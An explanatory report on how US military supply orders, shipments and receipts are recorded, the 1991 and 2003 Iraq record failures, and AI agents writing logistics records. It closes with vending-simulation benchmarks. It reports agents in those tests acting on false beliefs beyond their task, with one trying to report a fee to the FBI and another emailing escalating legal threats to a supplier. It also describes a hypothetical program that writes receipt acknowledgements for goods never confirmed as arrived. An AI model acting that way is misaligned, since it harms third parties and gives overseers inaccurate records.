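# Military supply and maintenance records when AI agents mark orders, shipments and repairs complete

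## How a military supply order is opened, tracked and closed

Military logistics means supplying an armed force, moving its goods and maintaining its equipment. Most people who make logistics decisions never see the goods. They rely on other people's records of what was ordered, shipped, received and fixed. A stock manager in the United States uses these records to decide whether to buy more fuel pumps, and a maintenance company overseas uses them to decide whether to order another one. If the records no longer match the goods, a unit may order what it already owns or wait for a part that nobody is sending.

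The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, uses standard messages to keep these records consistent, so that an Army company can order from a depot run by another organization. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys, stores and ships most common supplies for the US forces. It also publishes the manual that specifies who sends each message, when, and what it must contain.

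Clerks, warehouse staff and stock managers have traditionally made the entries, with ordinary software generating some of the routine ones. Scripted bots and AI agents can now make them too. A scripted bot is a program that repeats fixed steps in office software, such as copying a number from an email into a form, and it need not contain a language model. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools, which can include those that write entries in a supply system. An entry has the same format whoever writes it, so unless the system also stores the author and the evidence, a later reader cannot tell an agent's entry from one made by a sergeant who has just opened the box.

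### From the order to the carrier

When a mechanic in an Army company overseas finds that a truck's fuel pump has failed, the company's supply clerk sends a requisition, a unit's formal order for an item from the supply system. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Requisitioning* (2025), every requisition carries a 14-character document number: six characters for the ordering unit's address code, four for the date and four for a serial number. A pump ordered on March 1, 2026 might have the number W90ABC 6060 0012, where 6060 means the sixtieth day of a year ending in 6. The clerk adds a priority from 01 to 15, based on the importance of the unit's mission and the urgency of the need. The commander must personally review orders in the highest urgency class. Because the clerk has at best seen the broken pump, the requisition is good evidence that the company needs a new one but doesn't show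 whether any are in stock.

The order goes to the source of supply, usually the office that manages that item for all the forces. The source replies with a supply status, which the Defense Logistics Agency's *Status Reporting* (2024) defines as notice of the action the source is taking on ordered goods that have not yet shipped. The reply may be a backorder, a substitute item, a partial quantity or a rejection. In the DoD code list that LogTool reproduces, code BA means that the source is processing the item for release and shipment, and BB means a backorder against stock the source is still waiting for. A BA is normally based on a stock balance on a screen, and may be sent without anyone having checked the shelf. The manual therefore includes a message, the materiel release denial, for a depot to send when it cannot release what the source has told it to ship.

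Meanwhile the company opens a due-in, a record of an ordered item that it expects but has not yet received. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Materiel Receipt Acknowledgement* (2022) requires one for every requisition being filled from central ("wholesale") stocks, and requires the unit to revise the expected delivery date as status messages come in. According to the agency's *Due-In and Pre-Positioned Materiel Receipt* (2025), stock managers also keep due-ins for goods on their way into depots. They update these from delivery schedules, repair schedules, contract changes, cancellations and shipping notices, and send the depot an advance copy so that the receiving staff know what to look for. Because a due-in is a forecast built largely from other people's messages, it can reflect the latest messages even when the goods are not where those messages place them.

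The source of supply next sends the depot a release order. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLMS Introductory Training* describes two replies after the depot has acted, a release confirmation to the source of supply and a shipment status for the unit. The shipment status confirms that the shipper has released the goods to a carrier. It gives the release date and, where available, the carrier, a transportation control number for the freight and the numbers of any radio tags on the box. This entry is normally based on direct contact with the part, since depot staff have handled the pump, packed it and passed it to a driver. It does not show whether the pump has arrived. The Defense Logistics Agency tells units to treat it as notice that the shipment has been made, and warns that asking again will only produce another shipment status.

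A shipment status message is weaker evidence of departure in some cases than in others. When a manufacturer ships straight to the unit, the source of supply is responsible for the message, though it did not handle the goods. If a shipment misses its truck and the shipper rebooks it, the shipper sends a corrected status. But the hub that routes these messages, the Defense Automatic Addressing System (DAAS), does not pass corrections to recipients on the older message format, so a unit using that format may keep working from the first ship date. When a depot has not confirmed a release after 60 days and no receiver has acknowledged the goods, the Defense Logistics Agency has the source of supply issue a "pseudo" shipment status. This status has no control number or mode of transport, and it uses the message date as the shipment date.

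The Marine Corps reported in DPAS's *Assignment of Orphan Status and Shipping Translations* (2025) that ELMS, a DoD property and warehouse system, sets a shipping notice aside as an exception when no due-in matches it. Unless somebody searches for the notice manually, the goods are shipped to a warehouse that has no record that they are due.

### From the carrier to the shelf

On the pump's way from the depot to the company, a consolidation point may pack it with other boxes for the same region and send a second shipment status, sometimes under a different lead control number. The Defense Logistics Agency tells receivers not to overwrite the first message with the second. The pump then passes through a port or airfield on each side of the ocean and reaches a theater distribution point, the yard or warehouse where staff sort incoming cargo for the units in a region.

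Staff at these places see pallets, containers and labels. If a box already has a radio tag, a site that passes it on only has to read the tag and send a message recording the read. That entry shows that the tag was near a reader at a certain time, which is good evidence that the pallet was there too. It doesn't confirm that the depot packed the pump on that pallet.

Goods that have arrived in the region may not yet have reached the unit, and the Navy has separate codes for the two stages. It holds goods for ships at processing centers in 16 places, including Norfolk, Yokosuka, Bahrain and Djibouti. Code NL means that a ship's goods have reached the center for sorting and temporary storage, and code NW means that the center has delivered them to the ship. A part for a destroyer at sea can stay at NL for months, and the rules let the ship reply to the supplier more than once that it has not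 yet had a chance to collect it. Both codes are sent as supply status, the same type of message used earlier in the order for goods still waiting to ship. A program that reads only the message type, and not the code inside it, will therefore misjudge where the goods are.

When the box reaches the company, a clerk makes the receipt posting, the entry that adds received goods to a unit's stock or property record. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) requires it whenever the government takes custody of goods at their final destination, whether or not anybody has accepted them. The posting therefore shows that the unit has the item, but not that it is the right pump or that it works. How much the clerk has seen varies. Under DLA's *Materiel Receipt* (2024), staff at the agency's own depots inspect goods for kind, count and condition, but they can check kind either by looking at the part number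 on the bare item or by comparing the paperwork with the label. If goods arrive without usable documents, staff may build the receipt from packing lists, container markings, transport records or the shipper's advice, so some of the data in the entry doesn't come from inspecting the goods themselves.

Posting a receipt and storing the goods are also separate events. Depots have five business days from the carrier's handover to post a receipt, and seven or ten calendar days, depending on where the goods came from, to store them. An item counts as stored when it is in a recorded location from which staff can issue it without delay. A pump may therefore be in the building for some days before it appears in the record, or appear in the record some days before it is shelved. If shelf stock runs short, depots fill urgent orders from receipts still in process, but less urgent orders wait for proof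 of storage.

The last message is the materiel receipt acknowledgement, in which the receiver tells the supplier's manager whether the goods arrived. A unit sends one when it posts the receipt, but also when the due date passes with no receipt to post, so an acknowledgement does not always mean the goods arrived. A service may let an intermediate supply office post the receipt and acknowledge it on the user's behalf, even if the goods have not yet reached the user. It may also have the shipper or the consolidation point prepare the acknowledgement in advance and send it with the goods for the receiver to complete.

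Software already writes some acknowledgements. If a service's own system cannot produce them and the service has authorized it, the Defense Logistics Agency allows DAAS to generate them from a copy of the receipt message. An acknowledgement made this way contains no new observation, so if the clerk recorded receipt of a pump that never arrived, the manager will still get a confirmation that it did.

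### Five meanings of "complete"

People at different points in this chain can mean different things when they call an order complete. In the fuel pump example, the source of supply accepts the order on March 2. On March 4 the depot hands the box to a carrier and sends a shipment status. The box reaches the theater distribution point on a mixed pallet, and the yard crew puts the pallet in the wrong lane. The company posts no receipt and, because it is busy, does not report the pump missing. By April 17, 44 days after the ship date, the source may close its file because no acknowledgement has come, and it does. The 44-day period applies to the faster categories of overseas transport and excludes controlled items such as weapons.

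| Meaning of "complete" | Entry behind it | The fuel pump on April 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Order accepted | Supply status | True |
| Goods shipped | Shipment status | True |
| Goods delivered to an address | Carrier's or distribution point's delivery record | False |
| Goods counted by the unit | Receipt posting after a count | False |
| File closed | Source of supply's closing entry | True |

The truck still has no pump, though no one has written anything untrue. The source even states in its closing message that it closed the order because it never received an acknowledgement. The error arises when a person or program reduces the codes to "open" and "closed" and takes "closed" to mean "done".

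Each of the five meanings has a proper use. Shipment is enough for the depot to take a pump off its own balance. For goods that come direct from a manufacturer, acknowledgements help to document the payment file, so finance staff care more about that message than about whether the item is on the shelf. The mechanic can use only the fourth meaning. A field labelled "complete" is close to useless to anyone outside the office that filled it in unless it specifies which of the five it means, and an AI agent reading the field can guess the office's meaning no better than a human stranger could.

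"File closed" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the source's record of the shipment or the company's own record, the due-in. The due-in can stay open after the source has closed its record. The Defense Logistics Agency requires a unit to coordinate with its finance staff before clearing a due-in for any reason other than receipt, and to keep a record of the clearance that an auditor can follow.

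### Knowing where goods are and knowing who answers for them

In-transit visibility and accountability can each exist without the other. In-transit visibility is the ability to know what a shipment contains and where it is between origin and destination. Accountability is the duty of a particular person or organization to carry the goods on a property record and explain any loss. Tag reads and shipping messages support visibility, while receipt postings support accountability.

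According to ELMS's *Intransit Viewer* (2026), the viewer displays all goods shipped to the customer that the customer has not yet received. If the system counts goods as received only when someone posts a receipt, as such systems ordinarily do, the list will include a pump at sea, a pump that has fallen off a truck, and a pump that is on the company's workbench but has no posted receipt. The list is useful for deciding where to look for a pump, but it does not establish who has it.

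Accountability for goods can change hands without the goods moving. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) has a procedure for "in-place" sales, in which a military service buys stock that DLA continues to store in the same depot. DLA posts an issue from its own stock and a receipt under the new owner. The receipt is valid even though nothing was delivered. Checks therefore have to match the type of receipt, because a rule requiring a delivery for every receipt would flag these valid entries.

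With a tag read from the distribution point, the clerk looking for the lost fuel pump would know which yard to telephone. The read would not make the yard or the company accountable for the pump, and the depot has already taken it off its balance. Until someone finds the box and records its receipt, the company's due-in is the only open record at the receiving end showing that the pump is still owed. If a clerk or an agent clears that due-in because the source has closed its file, the company loses its own reason to keep looking.

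## What went wrong in the 1991 and 2003 Iraq campaigns

In the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq, US forces lost track of thousands of containers of goods, much as the company in the example lost its fuel pump. Both wars took place long before AI agents had access to supply systems. Most of the public evidence comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and was renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004. Its reports describe many of the same failures in both campaigns.

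### Containers of "general cargo" in 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States spent seven months moving an army to Saudi Arabia. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), crews there unloaded 576 ships and 10,002 aircraft by March 1991. Planners expected a long ground war and sent supplies for one, but it lasted 100 hours.

The problems with the records began before the ships sailed. Depots in the United States packed supplies into containers, and the paperwork for many of these listed the contents only as "general cargo". Crews at the Saudi ports had to open these containers to find out what they held and which unit they were for. This slowed ports that already had too few people and too little equipment to clear the cargo. As more containers arrived, the ones already waiting often ended up buried under them and were among the last to move.

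Nobody had set up a procedure for recording incoming supplies. In most cases the unit that had ordered an item never heard that it had reached the theater (the region where the forces were operating), and sometimes another unit took the item without signing for it. Units that had received nothing reordered items that were already in the theater.

Army aviation units reported a shortage of key repair parts. The managers of those parts in the United States told GAO that the theater had an ample supply, but that nobody could locate the parts or get them to the units that needed them. Both accounts were accurate, because the parts were in the theater but no record showed which container held them or where that container was.

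Careless packing was only part of the cause. *Containerization* (Bishop, 1993), a study by an Army lieutenant colonel, found that most depots filled in the standard transport documents correctly, but the documents did not require the item-by-item detail that people in the theater needed. Depots also put goods for several units into one container to save shipping space, so nobody could deliver the container straight to a user.

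Even good data was hard to send to Saudi Arabia. Sending a ship's cargo list required a 20- to 30-minute connection, which the military data network there could not sustain, so couriers often carried the lists on floppy disks. Carriers also sometimes moved containers to smaller ships mid-voyage without telling the Military Traffic Management Command, the Army organization that had booked the shipping.

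Bishop also describes units that found their own equipment at the port and drove off with it before anyone could record its receipt. This is a missed receipt, in which goods arrive but nobody enters them as received. The right units already had the equipment, but anyone relying on the record would have kept looking for it or sent more. Bishop reports that the inability to trace original shipments led to multiple shipments of the same supplies, which used up scarce space on ships and aircraft.

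The evidence on the Saudi ports is partly second-hand. GAO's auditors did no work in the theater and relied on Army studies and interviews with people who had been there. Bishop gives much the same account, based on sources that include the shipping command's own review and a general's memoir.

### How many containers crews had to open

Accounts of the 1991 war differ on what share of containers crews had to open, partly because they cover different movements. Bishop writes that the forces shipped almost 40,000 containers to Saudi Arabia and that crews there had to open about 28,000, roughly 70 percent. For the 28,000 figure, the study cites Lieutenant General William Pagonis's memoir, *Moving Mountains* (1992).

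A lower figure appears in the trade article *The Military's War on Invisibility* (MHL News, 2004), where Don Dees, a spokesman for the Military Traffic Management Command, says that about 40 percent of all containers had to be opened during Desert Storm. Dees gives no source and does not say which way the containers were traveling. GAO reports that military teams at US ports had to open most of the containers coming home, but gives no percentage.

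| Figure | Movement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 28,000 of almost 40,000 | United States and Europe to Saudi Arabia | Bishop, citing Pagonis's memoir |
| About 40 percent | Not stated | The shipping command's spokesman in MHL News, more than twelve years later |
| "Most" | Saudi Arabia to US ports | GAO, which relied on military officials |

The 28,000 figure is the best of these for the outward journey because it comes from a named source written within about two years of the war. The 40 percent may be a mistake for the 40,000 containers, but nothing in the article confirms this. The 28,000 is not a share of the 35,000 containers that came back, because it refers to the outward journey.

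### The journey home

The forces began returning in a hurry in March 1991. Many units packed their goods without counting them, and others left theirs for someone else to pack. Thousands of containers were still at sea or in Saudi ports when the war ended, and the forces sent them back unopened and without return documents. By April 1992, about 35,000 containers had gone back to the United States and Europe.

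Carriers track a container by the number stenciled on its side, but units had often painted their own names over it or covered the whole box in desert camouflage. Ships' cargo lists included containers that were not on board and omitted others that were.

Normally, when a unit returns goods, the depot receives notice and records them as due in. These containers arrived without notice. The managers who decide what to buy could not see the items until depot staff had counted them, and many items were missing from every command's records for over a year. GAO warned that managers might buy goods that were already being returned. Staff at the Army's Tank-Automotive Command tried to allow for the returns in their buying decisions, but in the three cases the auditors examined, actual receipts exceeded the expected amount by 7 to 550 percent.

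The missing packing lists also kept the Army from working out how much it had lost, because it had never recorded what it started with. The XVIII Airborne Corps said it never received about 50 of its containers. Shipping officials thought some had gone to a depot by mistake, that the corps had written down the wrong container numbers for others, and that some of the contents had come back in different boxes. Units of the 82nd Airborne Division were certain they had packed items that were missing on arrival, but they had no lists to prove it. Army investigators had several theft cases open.

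The delays also cost money because the Army leased many containers and owed the carriers a fee for each one it kept too long. The shipping command estimated that these fees would average $1,500 per container for the return, or $52.5 million for 35,000 containers. Defense Logistics Agency officials thought the total since the start of the deployment could exceed $150 million. Both figures were forecasts, and Army auditors had already found carriers overcharging. Bishop reports that a year after the war the military still could not account for 5,200 leased containers.

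The DoD told GAO that it had since regained accountability for nearly all the returned materiel. If so, most of the materiel missing from the records during the return had not been physically lost.

### What the forces fixed before 2003

In 1992 the Department of Defense (DoD) was planning a single system to show commanders all goods in transit, and was studying whether to run supply depots close to future war zones. An Army plan stressed recording what went into each container. The DoD expected the same problems in future conflicts unless it became better at tracking supplies.

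Some things improved in 2003. Dees told MHL News that the shipping command held cargo until it had an item-level list of the contents. US Central Command, which ran the war, required radio tags on shipments wherever feasible. These tags carry a list of a container's contents that a nearby electronic reader can pick up. The defense contractor SAIC said the tags kept supply staff better informed during the buildup.

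GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2005) examined nine items that troops in Iraq had reportedly run short of. Officials estimated that only about 30 percent of the pallets and containers entering the theater had tracking tags, although nobody had compiled data. Some shippers had no tags, and some had staff who did not know how to use them. Central Command could require tags but had no control over the organizations outside the theater that had to attach them. An Army assessment found that only half of the inspected tag readers in Kuwait worked, and a port in Bahrain that the auditors visited had no readers.

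These accounts may be compatible. Dees spoke for the command that arranged sea transport, while the 30 percent figure includes pallets, many of which came by air. The shipper's complete list is also little help to a sergeant in a yard where the reader is broken.

By 2003, the forces had a better way to describe a container's contents but still could not reliably track it to the receiving unit. According to GAO, military officials in the theater knew of no joint system that tracked supplies from producer to user, and used several separate systems instead.

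### Backlogs and repeat orders in 2003

The invasion of Iraq began on March 19, 2003. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2003), sent to Congress that December, found hundreds of pallets and containers stuck at distribution points, many duplicate requisitions, and vehicles that crews had stripped for parts. At the distribution center in Kuwait, goods sent back from Iraq without documents covered many acres, with broken and usable parts mixed together. The auditors visited Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar but not Iraq. They called their observations preliminary and had not verified all of the data.

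Much of the trouble occurred at the distribution center in Kuwait. It opened with a backlog of about 5,000 pallets and some 200 reservists, and did not reach its authorized staff of 965 until May 2003. Central Command had expected each pallet to hold goods for a single unit or place, as in peacetime. But the Defense Logistics Agency's warehouses in the United States, overwhelmed with orders, sent mixed pallets to make room. Staff at the center had to open these, sort the contents and rebuild the loads, and over 9,000 pallets piled up.

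According to RAND Corporation research that GAO cites, a box of small items for one unit took 5 to 10 days to get from the port of arrival to the supply office that had ordered it, while a mixed box, with items for several units, took 25 to 30 days. About one box in five was mixed.

Address codes also caused confusion. A unit that left part of its strength at home needed a second code so that the system would ship goods to the right place and bill the right account. The forces created about 10,000 new codes for the campaign and had to enter them by hand in each logistics system. Some codes were inactive, and some already belonged to other units. In April 2003, according to the distribution center's log, at least half of the pallets sent to Camp Doha were coming back because they did not belong there. Staff were handling the same cargo two or three times.

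Many units could not send or receive the messages their records depended on. Supply offices in the Army's 3rd Infantry Division received only about 2,500 of the more than 10,000 items they ordered between August 2002 and September 2003, and division officials blamed communications between the systems. The Marine Corps had brought two versions of its supply software, one for the front and one for the rear, and they could not pass orders to each other. Marines at the front ordered by email and satellite phone instead. They could not track these orders, and many ordered again.

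Units placed duplicate orders in 1991 as well as in 2003. The DoD's 1992 report to Congress, which GAO cites, found that slow processing had made users lose confidence in the supply system. Units misused high-priority codes and submitted multiple requisitions. Reordering was reasonable for a unit that had heard nothing, but the extra cargo added to the crowding at ports and yards and slowed later orders. Units heard nothing in 1991 mainly because nobody recorded arrivals, and in 2003 also because the software could not send back a status. Neither campaign produced a count of the duplicates, so the scale is unknown.

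### What the $1.2 billion gap measured

GAO's 2003 report found a $1.2 billion discrepancy between the materiel shipped to Army activities in the theater and the materiel those activities acknowledged receiving.

The $1.2 billion gap is the difference between what suppliers reported sending and what receivers confirmed. A pump counts toward the gap if a depot shipped it and no acknowledgement came back, whatever happened to the pump after it left. The figure did not come from counting goods on the ground, and the auditors did not claim that the Army had lost that much. They also had not fully verified the data behind it.

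The gap could therefore include goods still waiting in a yard, already in use, held by the wrong unit, or stolen. Some of it was probably real loss, since Army officials told the auditors that vehicles and expensive computer equipment had disappeared from distribution points in Kuwait.

In the 2005 study, Army officials named poor communications as a major factor in the gap, and GAO added the disruption from the new address codes. When communications fail, a unit can receive a shipment but be unable to report it. A wrong address code can misdirect a shipment or attach a receipt to the wrong unit's order. Both problems can occur without theft or destruction, which suggests that most of the gap consisted of missed receipts and of receipts that units had recorded but could not report, though no published breakdown confirms this.

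One Marine Corps case, separate from the Army's $1.2 billion, shows a similar gap between shipments and receipts. A battalion that maintained the Marines' amphibious armored vehicles ordered 84 generators between January and June 2003. Suppliers reported sending 140 to the theater, some of them to meet forecasts of what units would need. The battalion reported receiving 15, and neither the Marine Corps nor GAO could find the other 125.

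A battalion official said generators had gone into a warehouse in Kuwait instead of to the units. The warehouse's inventory software was not working properly in February 2003. If the official was right, many of the 125 generators had arrived but were not recorded as received, though nobody produced them to prove it. Meanwhile, Marines took parts from about 40 vehicles that were out of action to keep others running. Reported readiness stayed at about 89 percent for most of the period, so anyone watching only that number would have seen no problem.

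### Shortages that better records could not have cured

Troops in 2003 also went short for reasons unrelated to lost shipments. Of the nine items in GAO's 2005 study, seven were in short supply at some point. GAO blamed distribution alone only for the shortage of generators. It attributed shortages of tank track shoes, lithium batteries and armored Humvees to problems such as poor forecasts, late funding and slow production, and did not list distribution among the causes.

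In August 2003, the Army had 505 tires in stock for its five-ton trucks, while worldwide demand was more than 4,800 a month. Accurate records alone would not have fixed this shortage.

Truck shortages were a separate problem, because people could know exactly where goods were and still be unable to move them. The command that ran logistics in Kuwait needed 930 light and medium trucks when combat began and had 515. At one time, 1.4 million ration packs sat at a port waiting for transport. By contrast, 17 containers of rations sat at a base in Iraq for more than a week because nobody there knew about them, a problem that called for a record rather than more trucks.

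RAND's work on the 2003 campaign supports treating these problems separately. *Sustainment of Army Forces in Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Peltz, Halliday and colleagues, 2005) reports that nearly everyone judged the major combat operations a remarkable success, though some perceived severe logistics problems behind that success. RAND Arroyo Center's *Annual Report 2004*, in a summary of RAND's research, describes a supply system that was adequate for most goods but "operated on the edge" and sometimes broke down for spare parts.

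Many of the causes RAND Arroyo Center lists are physical. Troops depended on bottled water for longer than the planned five days, and carrying it took up trucks. Truck units arrived late, and the roads were worse than expected. The Army had funded only about 6 percent of the spare parts it was supposed to hold in reserve in Qatar and the United States. Two reserve ships carried parts, but these matched only about 20 percent of what units asked for. RAND also found an information problem, as support units could not send supply requests electronically during the attack.

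Both kinds of failure could affect a single item. At one point after the main fighting, the 4th Infantry Division needed 23,626 track shoes for its Abrams tanks. Suppliers had shipped 8,002, and the division had received 1,028. About two-thirds of the requirement had never left a supplier, so searching the yards in Kuwait would not have found it. Another 6,974 shoes, about 30 percent, had been shipped but, as far as the division knew, had not arrived. Some were presumably still on their way.

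The two kinds of failure also made each other worse. Staff who had to open unlabeled boxes had less time to load trucks, and goods that waited for trucks piled up until nobody could see what was underneath. The remedies differ, however, and GAO observed in 2005 that most of the DoD's reforms dealt with distribution, leaving several of the forecasting and funding problems without a lasting fix.

### If software had acknowledged every shipment

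Suppose that in 2003 the Army had run a program that read each shipment status, waited for the normal delivery time and then sent a materiel receipt acknowledgement. It could have run in the United States, next to the suppliers' systems, so poor communications in Iraq would not have affected it. Every shipment would soon have had a matching acknowledgement, whether or not it had arrived, and the $1.2 billion gap would have closed.

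The program would have been right about some of the goods. No published source shows how the $1.2 billion divided among the cases below.

| What had happened to the goods | The automatic acknowledgement | What would still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The unit had them and had posted a receipt, but its message failed | True | Nothing |
| The unit had them but had posted no receipt | True, by luck | The unit's own record still shows them as due |
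| They were on a pallet in a Kuwait yard | False | Someone has to find the pallet |
| They had gone to another unit | False | The unit that ordered them still has nothing |
| Someone had stolen them | False | Nobody has a reason to investigate |

The program worked from shipment data, so it had no information about arrival and could not tell the five cases apart. It would have corrected a record without hiding anything only in the first case. A program that worked from the unit's posted receipts could have made the same correction and would have sent nothing in the other four cases.

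If the Marine Corps had used the same program, the suppliers' records would have shown 140 generators received. The battalion would still have had only 15, and the Marines would still have been taking parts from about 40 vehicles. A manager checking those records would have had no reason to ask about the other 125 generators. In the Army's case, the auditors would have subtracted acknowledgements from shipments and found no difference, even though the program had not located a single box.

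## Where AI agents write logistics records, and how they get arrivals wrong

By late 2026, US forces were using or testing far more capable software than the imaginary program of 2003. How much harm such software can do to a record depends on its permissions. Software that can only read stock records may give someone a wrong answer, but it cannot change the records. If it can only recommend orders, a person still has to place them. Only software that can write entries can create a false receipt, which records goods as having arrived when they have not.

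A scripted bot applies the same rule every time, so a tester who finds one bad case can usually predict the others. An AI agent interprets what it reads, so it can handle a badly worded email that would stop a script, but it can also draw a wrong conclusion from a message that a script would have rejected.

### What the forces have deployed

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) already uses scripted bots to complete supply records, and it lists data entry and transaction processing among the jobs that suit them. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team at DLA Weapons Support whose bots completed more than 75,000 records across 20 uses and saved about 18,000 hours of staff time. The bots are built by experts in the agency's work who also have software training. They interview the employees who do a job, map its steps, and test the bot under varied conditions before putting it to work.

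Some of these bots retrieve proof of delivery, normally a carrier's record that it handed over goods at an address. This is stronger evidence of arrival than a shipping notice, but it doesn't show that the unit opened the box and counted the contents. Skelton doesn't explain what DLA does with the proof or whether any bot posts receipts.

Another group of DLA programs is harder to classify. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already run autonomously there, a figure from the agency's chief information officer. "Agentic AI" usually means language models that carry out tasks, but DLA has long used "bot" to mean a script.

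Some of the total could be DLA's older scripts. The agency had over 120 bots in 2021, according to ExecutiveGov's *DLA uses bots to automate processes, plans to boost bot development*. It was adding 40 a year and planned to double that, according to Nextgov's *Defense Logistics Agency Enlists ‘Citizen Developers’ to Grow its RPA Bot Army* (2021). At 40 a year, with none retired, DLA would have had more than 300 scripted bots by September 2026. The nearly 200 could therefore be scripts under a new label, new language-model agents, or a mixture. The label also does not show whether the programs write entries or only read them.

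Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, said at a conference in February 2026 that bots could do the work of more than a dozen employees but that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy, according to *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (Mahoney, 2026). The stated goal was for AI to support decisions, not make them. In the agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), published that March, Roberts described a "digital employee" that would assist human staff as something still to come.

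The plans DLA announced in August also kept agents in a supporting role. Goulait (2026), in *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*, describes a new center that will run for 18 months and is bringing the agency's data into one cloud environment. Its director, Major General Stephanie Howard, pictured AI agents running in the background and flagging items for staff to review. An agent that flags a late shipment in this way reads the record but does not change it.

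DLA has AI agents in customer service and IT, according to GovCIO Media's *AI’s Impact on Warfighting Starts With Logistics*. They let customers look up an order without calling a help desk that has to search 24 or 25 systems. For logistics operations, the agency considered tools such as ChatGPT but decided it needed more accurate and more deterministic systems, meaning ones that give the same output for the same input. Customers can also cancel orders through DLA's portal, which changes a record, but Roberts didn't specify in the March interview whether the AI assistant or ordinary portal software makes the change.

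DLA already uses software to create records in large numbers, though that software has no clear link to language models. Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025) reports about 10,000 automated contract orders a day. Roberts said the next step is to keep orders automated "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it". The software now presumably sends a person the orders its rules cannot process, so a person is most likely to notice that something is wrong in those orders. Roberts did not say what kind of software would take over that work.

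The Marine Corps "logistics decision engine" is a commercial platform called Manifest, made by the defense technology company Tagup. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes the work it would replace, in which a planner queries several supply and maintenance databases and builds a spreadsheet. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether the platform can do this in hours and compare possible plans by readiness, cost and risk. A few units already use it at lower levels. Tagup says Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25 percent and the amount of materiel handled by 30 percent in medical logistics.

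Manifest has a chat interface, which suggests it uses a language model, though the analysis behind it may use other methods. Defense One describes it as reading records and recommending plans, and mentions no function for writing entries. Its plans still depend on entries that others have written, so if a unit's inventory contains a false receipt, the plan will send that unit too little.

General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, has warned that adversaries might use AI to manipulate algorithms and mislead American logisticians, leading to "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). AI developers usually use "hallucination" for a model's own inventions, but Reed's warning did not concern any bot or agent in the command's own systems. In the same speech, he favored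 using AI to vary routes and predict demand.

| Software | Scripted bot or AI agent | What it does with records |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Weapons Support bots | Scripted bots | Retrieve data and complete records |
| DLA's nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" | Not established, possibly a mixture | Not established |
| DLA customer-service agents | AI agents, by DLA's description | Read order status; writing not established |
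| DLA "digital employee" | Planned AI assistant | Not established |
| Marine Corps Manifest | Decision software with a chat interface | Reads and recommends |

None of this shows an AI agent posting a false receipt in a military system. The evidence on how agents misjudge arrivals comes from simulated businesses, where researchers can see both what an agent did and where the goods were.

### A delivery date read as a delivery

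In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It could check its storage directly. To load the machine, it gave instructions to a second agent that stood in for a human worker. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

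When an agent placed an order, it received a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. The goods reached storage a few days later, and the agent was then notified by email that they were available.

Failed runs usually went wrong on the morning of the expected delivery date, when the first agent treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to load them. Deliveries could come later in the day, and the goods were not yet in storage, so the second agent reported errors. The first agent could have recovered by waiting for the email or checking storage again, but it usually tried to solve a problem that did not exist.

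In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed after failing to stock the machine, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. In another, o3-mini acted as if goods in transit had arrived and looked for someone to resolve the issue. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, which had no effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro also acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, and gave up with about half its starting money left.

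Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It emailed legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. This resembles a missed receipt, because the agent kept treating the goods as undelivered when they were already in storage.

The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether sales stopped when that space filled up. Across the models, they found little relationship between the two, with a correlation of 0.167. When they varied the memory of one model, GPT-4o mini, it did worse with more.

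Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked the second agent what it had done, while the other models generally gave an instruction and did not follow up. These checks may have helped Sonnet achieve the best average result, $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst result was $476, less than it had started with, and it sold nothing in at least one run.

Developers replaced these models long ago, and their timing was often off by only a few hours. In overseas military supply, the expected date and the actual arrival can be weeks apart, so an agent that made the same error could be wrong for much longer.

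*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger version of the task, giving each agent 20 vending machines, one shared warehouse and 180 simulated days. Orders normally took three days to reach the warehouse. Moving goods from there into a machine required a visit, which cost 35 yuan per machine per day. Every morning the agent received a report that listed goods in transit separately from goods in the warehouse and flagged delayed orders.

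Shi and colleagues ran each of five models three times. All 15 runs ended with more than the initial 40,000 yuan, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a conventional rule-based program, averaging about 309,000 yuan against the program's 211,000. The other four models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan.

On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock machines at seven sites while an order was still in transit. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total, but there were too few of the products it wanted, and the simulator rejected all 49 allocations. Shi and colleagues conclude that the plan needed a check of each product's stock. It is unclear whether Kimi K3 was also counting on the order in transit. After the rejection, it ended the day and waited for the delivery. The failing agents of 2025 had missed this simple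 recovery.

GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a similar mistake but later repeated it. On day 163 it made four requests, each for four units of a product that had only three left. After the simulator rejected them, the model sent the three units to one site. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way.

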